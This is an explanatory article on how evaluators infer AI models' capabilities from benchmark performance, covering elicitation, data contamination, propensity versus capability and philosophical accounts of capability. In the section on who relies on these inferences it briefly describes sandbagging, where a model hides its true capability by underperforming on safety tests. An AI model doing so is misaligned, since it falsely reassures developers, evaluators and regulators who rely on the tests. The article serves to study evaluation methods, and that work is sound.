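# Inferring the general capabilities of AI models from their performance on particular tasks

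## Models, tests and the inferences drawn from them

A test of an artificial intelligence (AI) model records the model's performance, which is what it did on certain tasks under certain conditions. The people who run or read the test mostly want to know the model's capability, which is what it would reliably succeed at under suitable conditions, with its output directed at the task. No test measures capability directly, so people have to infer it from performance. They can infer wrongly, because a model can score well without having the ability or score poorly despite having it.

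Most of the models are large language models, which take in text and put out text. They are neural networks, layered mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, classes them as "general-purpose AI", systems that perform many kinds of task where older software performed one. Nobody can test a general-purpose model on everything its users might ask of it, so evaluators have to infer its general capabilities from its performance on particular tasks.

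### From a prompt to a score

A tester who wants to know whether a language model can add four-digit numbers might type "What is 4817 + 2596?" This text is the prompt. Before it reaches the model, software splits it into tokens, which are whole words, pieces of words or pieces of numbers. The number 4817 may become a single token, or 48 followed by 17, in which case the model doesn't receive four separate digits, and this can change the result. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who began experimenting with OpenAI's language model GPT-3 in June 2020, reported that its arithmetic improved enormously when the numbers contained commas, because of how the software encodes numbers as tokens.

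The model uses the prompt to compute a probability for each token, or piece of text, that could come next. GPT-3 has about 51,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A sampling procedure picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the extended text back into the model, repeating until the answer is complete. The tester can adjust how tokens are picked with a setting called temperature. At high temperatures the procedure often picks unlikely tokens, and at temperature zero it always picks the most likely one. Suppose the model gives the correct sum, 7413, a probability of 0.6, and treat that answer as one token for simplicity. Sampling directly from the probabilities gives the correct answer in about six runs out of ten, while sampling at temperature zero gives it every time, with the same model and prompt. Gwern therefore advised a high temperature for fiction and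 a low one for questions with a single right answer.

One sum is weak evidence, so testers use a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The score is usually the share of tasks that the model gets right, but it also depends on the rule. If the rule compares the output with "7413" character by character, then "7,413" counts as a mistake.

Many tests also wrap the model in a scaffold, the software that supplies prompts, tools, memory and repeated attempts. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), calls this software a "harness" and defines an AI agent as a language model plus a harness. The harness writes the prompts, processes the answers, calls external tools and repeats these steps without a human in between. If the scaffold includes a calculator, a sum becomes trivial, but the model has done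 little more than pass on the right figures. How to divide the credit between a model and its scaffold is an open problem, according to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (Anwar, Saparov and colleagues, 2024).

A score therefore describes both the model and the way it was tested. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes this point about red-teaming, the practice of deliberately trying to provoke harmful output. The rate of harmful output that testers observe depends on the model, but also on how they provoke and score it, which threat they have in mind and how they sample, so they can change the rate without changing the model.

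### Training and elicitation

Developers build a language model in stages, and test results depend on which stage the model has reached. In pre-training, which takes weeks or months, they train the network on billions or trillions of examples, adjusting its weights so that it predicts text better. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it is given and so may not answer a question. Gwern warned testers that a prompt asking how many eyes a horse has might lead to a knock-knock joke.

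Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the developer scores the model's outputs and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The scores may come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers have also used reinforcement learning to produce reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before the final answer and so use more computation on each question.

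Elicitation is any procedure meant to bring a model's performance up to what it is capable of. Methods include better prompts, worked examples, more attempts, better scaffolds and fine-tuning. The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) is voluntary guidance on general-purpose AI (GPAI) for companies that must comply with the EU's AI Act. It defines model elicitation as technical work to "systematically enhance" a model's capabilities, among other things, so that testers can measure the full range it can likely attain. This wording is slightly awkward because, if elicitation enhances capabilities, a high score afterwards might reflect an ability that the procedure added.

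### Three inferences

Readers of test results tend to conflate three inferences: that a model has a capability because it succeeded on a task, that it lacks the capability because it failed, and that its performance on some tasks reflects its general ability. Each inference needs separate evidence and can be wrong for different reasons.

A model's success on a test is misleading when the answers were in its training data. If the data included the line "4817 + 2596 = 7413", a model could reproduce it and still fail on 4818 + 2596. This is called data contamination. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, many models may have trained on the benchmarks used to test them. Most developers neither track nor disclose this, and outsiders can hardly check it. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) cites an audit by Balloccu and colleagues of 255 studies that had used OpenAI's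 ChatGPT chatbot. In a single year, those studies exposed about 4.7 million benchmark samples to the models behind it. This does not prove that any model later trained on the samples, but it makes it hard to be sure that a public benchmark was not in a model's training data.

A model's failure at a task is misleading when something other than a lack of ability causes it. The standard example is adding large numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recounts that language models did this badly until testers prompted them to work step by step, and then performance jumped. A model that answers at once has to begin with the leftmost digit, but every digit except the last depends on whether the column to its right carries. In the running example, the sum starts with 7 and not 6 because the hundreds column carries, its second digit is 4 and not 3 because the tens column carries, and its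 third is 1 and not 0 because the units column carries. The model does a limited amount of computation in the pass that produces each token. Gwern had described the resulting difficulty in GPT-3, where a problem may need more consecutive steps than fit into one pass, even when the model can do each step on its own. Writing the steps down spreads them over many passes. A tester who asked only for the final answer would have concluded that the models could not add.

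Inferring a general ability from particular tasks goes wrong when the tasks are unrepresentative. In one study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday culture in the United States but only 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. The same models would have scored well on a "cultural knowledge" benchmark made up only of American questions. Such gaps are hard to predict from human experience. A person who can count to 100 can also count to 83, but Anwar and colleagues note that GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, was markedly less accurate at counting when the answer was an uncommon number like 83 than when it was a common one like 100.

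### Gwern's remark about GPT-3

The best-known statement about inference from failure is a tweet of 17 July 2020, in which Gwern (2020) reminded users of GPT-3 that "Sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence." He added that when GPT-3 had seemed to fail, he had nearly always eventually found a prompt and settings that worked, so the failure had been his. The sentence is also a heading on his web page about the model, where he explains that what matters is whether any prompt works, and a tester has tried only some.

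The asymmetry is logical, since one example can show that a working prompt exists, whereas the claim that none exists covers every prompt anyone could write. In one of Gwern's cases, GPT-3's published result on a benchmark called Word in Context was below chance, and better prompting raised it above 70%. In another, the critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had used AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that ran on an altered version of GPT-3, to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay put the failed questions to GPT-3 itself, it solved half of them.

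"Prove" is too strong for what a correct answer shows. A model that guesses on yes-or-no questions is right half the time, and a tester who tries hundreds of prompts and keeps the best one will eventually keep one that worked by chance. A model can also have knowledge without being capable in the sense used here, since one correct sample does not make it reliable.

Taken literally, the remark would make it impossible to support any claim of inability, but Gwern did not take it that way. He listed four common causes of error in GPT-3: too little room for text in the prompt, poor prompts, the division of text into tokens, and noisy sampling. He wrote that he ruled these out before he started to consider that language models might be unable to do the task. In a test of parity, he set the sampled answers aside and read the model's probabilities for 0 and 1 directly. They stayed almost exactly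 even however many examples he added to the prompt, whereas a model with even a partial grasp of the task should have favoured one answer. This is decent evidence that GPT-3 was not learning parity from examples in the prompt, though the test did not cover other ways of posing the problem. A failure is stronger evidence of inability when a model that has the ability would have been likely to succeed under the same procedure. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* therefore calls for a positive control, a reference model known to have the ability.

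### Who relies on these inferences

Developers of the most advanced models use such inferences to decide whether to release a model. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report by an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, describes how the forum's members test whether a model could, for example, help someone with basic training build a biological weapon. Companies specify such capabilities in advance, along with the safeguards each would require. One common method compares a new model with an older one that the company has already judged safe. If the new model scores consistently lower on biology benchmarks, the company infers that it poses no greater risk. This method infers low ability from a low score, and ability at weapons work from answers to general biology questions, and both inferences can fail at once. Underestimating a model's abilities can put a dangerous model on the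 market without the safeguards it needs, while overestimating them wastes money, delays release and restricts harmless use. In 2025 several developers accepted those drawbacks and added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Safety evaluators inside and outside companies have to interpret low scores. The Frontier Model Forum asks them to check whether a low score reflects limited ability, a refusal to answer, or sandbagging, where a model hides its true capability by underperforming. If evaluators miss a hidden ability, their report falsely reassures everyone who relies on it. They can also credit a model with an ability it lacks, which uses up attention that may be needed later for a real danger.

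Regulators mostly rely on tests that other people run, so they write rules about the quality of those tests. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* calls for internal validity, meaning results that are as accurate as possible in the test setting, and external validity, meaning results that are a good proxy for the model's behaviour outside it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thinks the Code may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. Regulators who overestimate a model's capabilities may impose useless or harmful rules, while underestimating them leaves the public exposed to risk.

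For their theories, cognitive scientists need to know whether a model has a competence, the underlying capacity that explains good performance and can be present when performance is poor. This is hard to establish from test results. In research on theory of mind, the ability to reason about what others believe, Anwar and colleagues point out that conclusions about the same ability differ between papers depending on the test items used. Researchers who trust successes too readily credit a model with reasoning when it has exploited a quirk of the items. They can also trust failures too readily and claim that a whole class of networks cannot do something, which the next prompt may refute.

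People who never see a test also pick up errors from the literature. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. They estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state conclusions about "AI" as a category rather than about the models tested. Yet the median paper tested a model 10.45 points behind the best then available on an index that combines many benchmarks, or about 1.3 times the gap between Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Among the 746 papers that gave a date of testing and used a model with an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, so the size of the gap is less certain than the fact that the models tested were behind. Of the full-text papers on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was switched on.

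Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of a small, cheap model without reasoning, tools or web search. The study's abstract reports that language models fail at diagnosis, a newspaper runs the headline "AI fails at clinical diagnosis", and a doctor who reads it draws a reasonable but unsupported conclusion. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any study on a newer model, so they have shown that such mistakes are easy to make, but not how many published conclusions are false.

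### Capability and propensity

A model may also fail at a task it can do because it tends to do something else. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) use "propensity" to mean a systematic tendency, such as bias, risk-taking or flattery. Their example is a system that can find the most productive way to assign staff to tasks, but chooses a worse one because of bias when the staff's age or gender is a factor. Testing its planning ability on neutral cases would not reveal the bias.

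The two differ in their mathematics. More of a capability helps, or at least does no harm, whereas a propensity can cause failure by being too strong or too weak. Consider a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The average payoffs are 10, 15 and 5 dollars, so the middle option is best. A very cautious model takes the certain 10 and a reckless one gambles on the 500, and both may be perfectly able to work out the averages. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues write the probability of success as

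P = A × σ(a(θ − L)) × σ(a(U − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's propensity, L and U are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task, a sets how sharply success falls off at the limits, and A scales the peak to 1. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 as x grows. Both factors are high only when θ lies between L and U. As U goes to infinity, the last factor becomes 1, which leaves a standard capability curve, on which more capability is always better.

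To test the formula, the researchers wrote multiple-choice questions easy enough that a lack of ability would rarely explain a wrong answer, and pushed six families of models towards one extreme or the other on four traits, including risk aversion. Propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks not used in the estimate, and propensity and capability together predicted success better than either did alone. The researchers induced these tendencies and chose questions sensitive to them, so the result is weaker evidence of how much propensities matter in ordinary benchmarks, where they acknowledge that other factors often dominate.

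Both what a model can do and what it tends to do matter for safety. A model that refuses every question about pathogens may score near zero on a biology benchmark and still have the knowledge. Anwar and colleagues note that evaluators cannot tell from a benchmark score whether a capability is suppressed in this way or absent. Conversely, a model that can do harm may seldom do so. *PropensityBench* (2025), which examines what models would do if they had dangerous tools, found that general capability was largely unrelated to safe behaviour under pressure. Capability and propensity also require different tests. To test for a capability, evaluators look for the conditions that produce the best performance, and a few clear successes can provide much of the evidence. To measure a propensity, they count how often the behaviour occurs under the conditions of actual use, and a prompt designed to elicit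 it would distort the count.

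## What it means for a model to have a capability

The definition of capability used so far condenses an account by the philosophers Harding and Sharadin in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024). They noticed that researchers constantly say models have capabilities without explaining what this means. They borrowed from a long debate about human abilities, in which one familiar proposal is that people can do whatever they would do if they tried. It is hard to say what "trying" could mean for a language model without assuming that models have intentions.

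### A naive test and its defects

Before testing an ability, a tester has to decide what counts as exercising it. Harding and Sharadin use the example of Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A tester could hand him vases and check his verdicts, or have him list the features that give forgeries away. The tester must also fix the background conditions, such as the lighting and the time Kevin has for each vase, or the prompt wording and sampling settings for a model.

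The naive protocol is to ask the model one question under one set of conditions and conclude that it has the ability if and only if it succeeds. This protocol fails three requirements that a sensible account of capability should meet.

One requirement is reliability, since a single success may be luck. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks every token at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer a language model could give, so judging by single successes would occasionally credit it with almost any capability. A single failure is weak evidence too. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) says a failure may come from unstable generation, ambiguous wording or errors in reading the answer, so it defines capability as a stable pattern over groups of similar questions.

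An account of capability must also separate competence from performance. Someone who can spot forgeries doesn't lose that ability when the light is poor. Likewise, testers can raise a model's score by adding worked examples to the prompt or changing how the software splits text into tokens, but it would be odd to conclude that each change altered the model's abilities.

Finally, success should not be a coincidence. Kevin might label every vase correctly because he has already seen them with their labels. Or he might be sorting them by condition, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. He would be perfectly reliable on these vases, but a well-preserved forgery that was new to him would fool him.

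Harding and Sharadin think that most practitioners implicitly hold a simple view: a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under some set of background conditions. This view requires reliable success but allows a competent model to perform badly under other conditions. However, it doesn't rule out coincidental success. For example, if a tester writes the correct sum into every prompt, any model that can copy will reliably give the right answer, and the view would count it as able to add.

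### The conditional analysis

On the conditional analysis, a model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions B, its output is reliably a success across questions whenever the best explanation of that output is that it is directed at the task. In terms of probability, this requires P(success | directed at the task, B) to be high for some B, rather than P(success | B), as on the simple view.

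Harding and Sharadin call an output that meets the "if" clause a case of trying, but their account doesn't depend on the word. A good explanation of an output should predict what the model would have done if the input had been different, which gives them a behavioural test. The output should change when the tester changes the input in a way that is relevant to the task, and otherwise stay the same.

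Take a model that answers 57 when the question is 23 + 34. Changing 23 to 24 is relevant to addition, and replacing the plus sign with the word "plus" is not. Here is what to expect from three prompts that can all produce 57 at first:

| Prompt | After changing 23 to 24 | After replacing "+" with "plus" | Best explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is 23 + 34? | 58 | 57 | Adding |
| Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34? | 57 | 57 | Repeating the requested number |
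| Whatever I ask, output a random number between 50 and 60. What is 23 + 34? | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | Picking a number at random |

The tester can confirm that a model is repeating the requested number by changing the 57 in the instruction to 41, which should change the output to 41. One check may not expose random picking. If all eleven numbers are equally likely, the output will still be 57 after one rewording one time in 11, but after each of three rewordings only one time in 1,331.

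The test doesn't require a correct answer. If a model gives 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34 however the tester words the question, it is probably trying to add and failing.

Harding and Sharadin turn the definition into a protocol with five steps:

1. Settle what counts as doing the task, and generate many questions.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 under each.
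3. Put every question to the model.
4. Check whether each output is directed at the task, using a test chosen in advance, and throw away those that are not.
5. Conclude that the model has the ability if it reliably succeeds on the remaining questions under at least one set of conditions, and that it lacks the ability if there is no such set.

Suppose a tester gives a model 1,000 sums, and it refuses 400, attempts 600 and answers 588 correctly. An ordinary benchmark would give it 58.8%, whereas the protocol gives it 98%. If the prompts contain the answers and the model copies all 1,000, the benchmark gives it 100%, but the protocol excludes every answer, so there is no score. The tester has to choose the check in step 4 beforehand, or they might be tempted to dismiss failures as non-attempts.

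The evidence does not fully support the negative half of step 5, because the tester has tried only some of the possible conditions, which is also the reason behind Gwern's remark. Harding and Sharadin also concede that their behavioural test has limits. In translation, for example, nearly any change to the text changes the correct answer, so there may be no irrelevant change to make. The test also cannot distinguish between two processes that always produce the same outputs. For such cases, they suggest examining the model's internal workings.

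### Success without competence

The best-documented case of coincidental success comes from natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the judge". A model could get this right by processing the grammar, or by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. A model using that shortcut would wrongly answer yes if the first sentence were "The actor was paid by the judge".

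McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, suspected that models had learned this shortcut because MNLI, a standard training set, has 2,158 examples that fit it and only 261 that contradict it. They generated 30,000 new sentence pairs from templates. In half of them, the shortcut or one of two narrower versions of it gives the wrong answer.

BERT, a Google language model, scored 84% on the standard test after fine-tuning on MNLI. On the new pairs, it scored at least 95% wherever a shortcut gave the right answer. Where the shortcuts were misleading, it scored 16%, 4% and 16% on the three types, while guessing would have given 50%. It scored 0% when the only difference between the two sentences was that the subject and object had swapped places ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). People recruited online averaged only 76% on the new pairs, but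 they did about equally well whether or not the shortcuts gave the right answer. So the difficulty of the sentences doesn't explain why BERT did so much worse when the shortcuts were misleading.

Swapping subject and object is a relevant change, but BERT's answer stayed the same, so word matching best explains much of its success on the standard test. McCoy and colleagues also retrained BERT with 30,000 extra examples of the same kinds as the new pairs, none identical to a test item. Its accuracy on the new pairs rose to 100%, while its score on the standard test moved only from 84.1% to 84.4%. The standard test score was therefore hardly any help in telling a model that relied on the shortcut from one that had mostly dropped it. But the retrained model had not clearly learned the general rule either. When the researchers left some sentence types out of the extra training, BERT scored 97%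 on one of these types and 0% on another.

Memorisation is the other source of false evidence. Harding and Sharadin cite work by Kıcıman and colleagues, who tested GPT-4's causal reasoning and found that it had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a public dataset of 108 pairs of variables where the task is to say which variable causes the other. *Causal Parrots* (2023) likewise denies that high accuracy on these pairs shows causal inference, and adds that the compilers of the dataset don't guarantee that all its answers are right. A tester can look for memorisation by giving the model part of an entry and seeing whether it supplies the rest. If it does, a good score on those pairs is no evidence that the model can reason about causes, though it may still be able to. Fresh questions are more informative. *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced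 a new set and found that the models of the time handled causal questions about common knowledge well but struggled with less familiar ones.

A model or person can have a capability even when they rely on a shortcut or a good memory. If Kevin had memorised every Ming vase in existence, Harding and Sharadin would grant that he could detect forgeries. If he works for an auctioneer who only handles vases he has already seen, he has an ability specific to that job. Similarly, a model that has memorised a set of answers can do the task in a deployment where no other questions come up. Whether a claim of ability is true therefore depends on which questions it covers.

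### Where the model ends and the scaffold begins

A name like GPT-4 can refer to several things. The core is a mathematical function that turns a list of tokens into a score for each token that might come next. The system around it includes a tokenizer, which splits the text, and a sampling procedure. Commercial products often add hidden instructions, content filters and tools. Harding and Sharadin identify the model with the core function, which its weights and architecture determine, and treat everything else as background conditions. They point out that researchers vary these conditions when they test models.

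They regard this choice as largely a convention and offer a rule for making it, the "fixed point" perspective. To the extent that a feature of the scaffold stays the same in all evaluations of a model, it makes sense to count it as part of the model. If researchers try several tokenizers, the tokenizer is a background condition. If a company only ever tests its chatbot with a certain filter in place, the filter is part of the model. When a scaffold chains many calls to a language model in complicated ways, they would call the whole system a new model.

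The distinction between what a model can do and what a product built on it can do matters for safety. If a filter catches every piece of hate speech before it reaches the user, the product can't produce hate speech, but on this account the model inside it still can. A developer who publishes the model's weights releases that capability without the filter.

A model may be unable to do a task that a larger system containing it can do. *No LLM Solved Yu Tsumura's 554th Problem* (2025) reports that leading models of the time failed at a published mathematics problem. Each model had one attempt and could not look up the solution. The paper predicts that a model with access to an automatic theorem prover would solve the problem if it could translate it into the prover's notation.

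Tools expose a weakness in the definition. If a calculator is a background condition the tester may choose, then bare weights that pass sums to the calculator seem to qualify as able to add, because the outputs are correct and depend on the numbers but not the wording. The fixed-point rule helps if the calculator is present in every test, because the ability then belongs to the weights and calculator together. If the calculator is present in only some tests, the tester has to decide which tools to allow before asking what the model can do, and the definition doesn't specify which.

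### Hard cases

A prompt that contains the answer to its own question clearly doesn't test whether a model can add, since the output depends on the supplied answer and not on the numbers. A prompt that contains a table of all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers is harder to rule out. A model that looks up the right entry responds to relevant changes, ignores irrelevant ones and is always correct. It therefore seems to count as able to add two-digit numbers, and only a longer sum would show that it was looking up answers rather than calculating them. Many useful prompts fall between these two cases. If a tester explained long multiplication in detail to a model that could only add, it would be unclear whether the prompt had revealed an ability to multiply or supplied one.

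Fine-tuning raises the same problem, which a later section examines. Harding and Sharadin treat the fine-tuned model as a different model, so they don't count its success as the original's. But if the fine-tuning took very little computation, they accept that success as indirect evidence that the original already had the ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs explicit training to acquire it. This criterion is clearer but seems too strict, because it would count a skill as absent even if it appeared after training on ten examples.

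If a model tries to answer only 5 of 1,000 questions and gets all 5 right, its success rate on the questions it tries to answer is 100%. But a model with a true rate of only 55% would also get five out of five about once in twenty times. The five may also have been the easiest questions, and a statistical correction for the small sample would not fix that. Harding and Sharadin advise caution about claims of ability in such cases and suggest looking at the model's internal states.

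A model that never tries to do a task is a worse problem for the theory. Harding and Sharadin think that safety training based on human preferences mostly changes how often a model tries to do harmful things, and leaves intact its ability to do them when it tries. If such training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech, one would want to say that the model had lost the ability, even though it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. Philosophers know this problem from cases of people who are unable even to attempt something. Harding and Sharadin mention a possible repair, which is to require that the model have a practically available action, meaning a reasonably probable one, that would accomplish the task if attempted. Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of repair works.

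Finally, a model might answer each question of some kind correctly once in a thousand attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for the probability of success: a vanishingly small one, below which success is practically impossible, and a higher one, above which the model counts as reliably capable. One in a thousand would normally fall between them. Under ordinary sampling, the model is unreliable and so lacks the ability. But if a scaffold draws 5,000 independent attempts and a program recognises correct answers, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99.3%, and the combined system is reliable.

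The checking program may be responsible for much of the success, because even UNIFORM would find a correct answer with enough attempts. It therefore helps to compare the model with chance. *The Master Key Hypothesis* requires average performance to be significantly above a baseline and to remain so when the wording changes slightly. If the answer is a single token out of the roughly 50,000 in GPT-3's vocabulary, UNIFORM finds it about once in 50,000 attempts. A model that finds it once in 1,000 succeeds about fifty times as often, so it has probably learned something relevant to the task, even though it can't do the task reliably.

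### Rival notions

The conditional analysis has competitors, some of which answer different questions. In linguistics and psychology, the usual notion is competence. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) describes competence as a system's internal knowledge and performance as the use of that knowledge. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction. A native speaker who says "I swimmed yesterday" still knows the past tense of "swim". Infants drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support, which suggests they expect it to fall. Removing an obstacle to performance can also confirm that a competence is missing. Researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, in case his vocal tract was all that kept him from speaking. He learned some signs and short phrases but not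 syntax.

Competence in this sense can extend further than capability. A speaker's grammar covers sentences with hundreds of nested clauses, yet there may be no real conditions in which anyone would reliably understand them. Competence is also harder to test, because the tester has to infer the cause of the behaviour. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, treat this as inference to the best explanation. Failures on varied versions of a task count against a competence only if nothing else explains them equally well. The next section covers those other explanations. Researchers also disagree about which knowledge to look for. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects to linguists who require models to show "deep structure", on the grounds that this requirement comes from their theories rather than from language.

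Experimenters can get closer to competence by supplying the earlier steps of a task. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which deals with models that process images as well as text, defines capability on a task X as

Cap(X; a) = P(X = 1 | do(A = a))

where X = 1 means success and do(A = a) means that the experimenter sets the prerequisites of the task to state a. They can be left alone, supplied correctly or deliberately corrupted. If the task is to add two numbers in a photograph, for instance, reading the digits is a prerequisite. A model that fails on the photograph but succeeds once it has the digits as text can add, and has trouble reading. The result depends on the experimenter's list of prerequisites being right.

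Another approach identifies a capability with a computation inside the network. On this view, a model can add if some part of it computes sums, whether or not that part is active when someone asks for one. This would help researchers find abilities that safety training has suppressed, but they can't yet reliably locate such computations in large models. The approach also appeals to people who distrust behavioural evidence. *AI Safety Collides with the Overattribution Bias* (Rushing, 2024) examines some scientists' recommendation to treat behaviour as evidence of a cognitive capability only if some theoretical feature of the system justifies the inference.

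Finding a relevant representation inside a model is not enough to show that the model can do the task. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) argues that language models rely partly on internal representations and not only on memorised look-up. In Yetman's account, an internal state counts as a representation if it carries information about something, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour, and the state has a causal role in that behaviour. Robust behaviour need not be successful. Someone who consistently holds a map the wrong way round will consistently get lost, even though they have a map. BERT may be a similar case. It scored 0% when McCoy and colleagues swapped subjects and objects, but they think it most likely had information about both, because the same model did well on other grammatical tests.

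Statisticians sometimes treat a capability as a latent factor, a hidden variable that accounts for differences between the scores of many models. A latent factor describes how a population of models varies, so it doesn't by itself show whether a particular model can do a particular task.

Safety evaluators often use "capability" more loosely, to mean an upper bound on the score that anyone could plausibly get out of a model on a test of some dangerous skill. They still look for the conditions under which the model does best, but they relax the other requirements. Harding and Sharadin accept that the threshold for reliability depends on the capability, and that for some harmful capabilities, success in a single situation may be cause for concern. It also matters less whether the model succeeds by coincidence. A model that recites a memorised recipe for a toxin has shown no ability in chemistry,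 but the recipe still works. The success may even be the user's, since inexperienced programmers might be able to create malware with the help of a model that couldn't create it alone. This upper bound can be far higher than the model's capability in the stricter sense. It is also hard to establish, because any score that testers obtain shows only that the maximum is at least that high.

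## Failures that do not show inability

How much a failure reveals depends on how likely the model was to fail if it had the ability. Suppose a tester thinks it equally likely that a model can and can't do a task. If it can't, the chance that it fails the test is 0.99. If it can, the chance is still 0.6, because the test is a bad one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the ability, given that it failed, is

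P(capable | failure) = (0.5 × 0.6) / (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.99) ≈ 0.38

The tester started at 0.5, so the failure is only weak evidence of inability. If better testing cuts the 0.6 to 0.05, the same failure lowers the probability to about 0.05.

Improving a bad test is more useful than repeating it. Five independent failures would lower the probability that the model has the ability to about 0.08, but failures with a common cause are not independent. If the software cuts off every answer after 50 tokens, the fifth failure provides almost no evidence beyond the first.

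Sometimes a model appears to fail because the test software is faulty. *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a paper on how models apply rules whose exceptions have exceptions, at first reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 solved only 7 of 11 such problems at a low reasoning setting. A later revision withdrew the result. No script in the project reproduced it, and in a rerun the model solved all 11 problems. The paper now attributes the failure to the test software and has dropped the theory based on it.

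### Three kinds of auxiliary factor

An auxiliary factor is a cause of failure that is separate from the capability being tested. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) sort these factors into three kinds and argue that language model researchers neglect them. Psychologists use the distinction between competence and performance both to question successes and to excuse failures, but language model researchers use it almost only to question successes.

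An auxiliary task demand is something a test requires in addition to the ability being tested. It must worsen performance and be conceptually separate from that ability. Testers easily miss such demands because a step that is trivial for a person may not be trivial for a model.

A second kind of failure comes from a limit on computation while the model is answering. Theoretical work by Merrill and Sabharwal shows that transformers, the networks behind most language models, cannot solve many step-by-step problems in the single pass that produces one token. Writing out intermediate steps eases the limit, as it did for the sums in the first section, but the written steps could be considered a kind of help. An experimental model by Geiping and colleagues instead refines its internal state over several rounds without writing anything, and the tester sets the number of rounds. One test sentence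 was about someone who put glow sticks in jars to make lamps, and had to buy larger jars because the (blank) were too big. With the same weights and the same sentence, the model gave "jars" the higher probability after a few rounds and the correct answer, "glow sticks", the higher probability after more.

The third kind is mechanistic interference, where one process inside the network disrupts another. The evidence comes from small transformers trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, on which 9 + 5 = 2. Nanda and colleagues looked inside such networks during training and found that they memorised the training sums and also formed a general method of adding. For a while the memorised answers still affected the output, so scores on new sums stayed low even though the general method was in place. Scores rose only after further training had removed the memorised answers.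 Zhong and colleagues found that even fully trained networks can run several algorithms for the same task at once, and Millière and Rathkopf infer that a cruder algorithm could spoil the output of a better one. These networks are tiny and were trained on a single task. Testers can rarely trace interference in a large commercial model, so it is easy to excuse a failure this way even though the claim is hard to check.

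### Grammar by question and by probability

Extra task demands are the explanation for such failures with the best experimental support, much of it from research on grammar. A researcher can test whether a model has learned that English verbs agree with their subjects by asking it which is better, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied". To answer correctly, the model must have learned the rule, but it must also judge the sentences and report its judgement. The researcher can instead compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two sentences.

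Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, compared prompting with direct measurement of a model's probabilities. They tested six models, three from the Flan-T5 family and three versions of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. The four tasks were predicting the last word of a sentence, choosing the more plausible of two last words ("The archer released the arrow" or "interview"), judging one sentence, and comparing two. They ran each task with three prompt wordings and with the direct measurement. Probabilities generally gave better or similar results. Prompted answers agreed less with the probabilities as the tasks became less like next-word prediction.

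Linguists have drawn broad conclusions from prompting models. One group asked GPT-3 for grammaticality judgements and decided that it critically lacked understanding of even common words. Hu and Levy conclude that a negative result of this kind can't settle whether a model has learned a rule. They also point out that outsiders are losing access to the token probabilities that a better test requires. Two days before a conference accepted their paper, OpenAI stopped giving users arbitrary token probabilities for one of its GPT-3.5 models.

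Hu and Frank (2024) made the same comparison between prompting and direct probabilities in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. Millière and Rathkopf report that direct probabilities again gave different and often better results, across model sizes and datasets. If the demands of prompting affect small models more, then prompting exaggerates the gap between how much grammar small and large models have learned.

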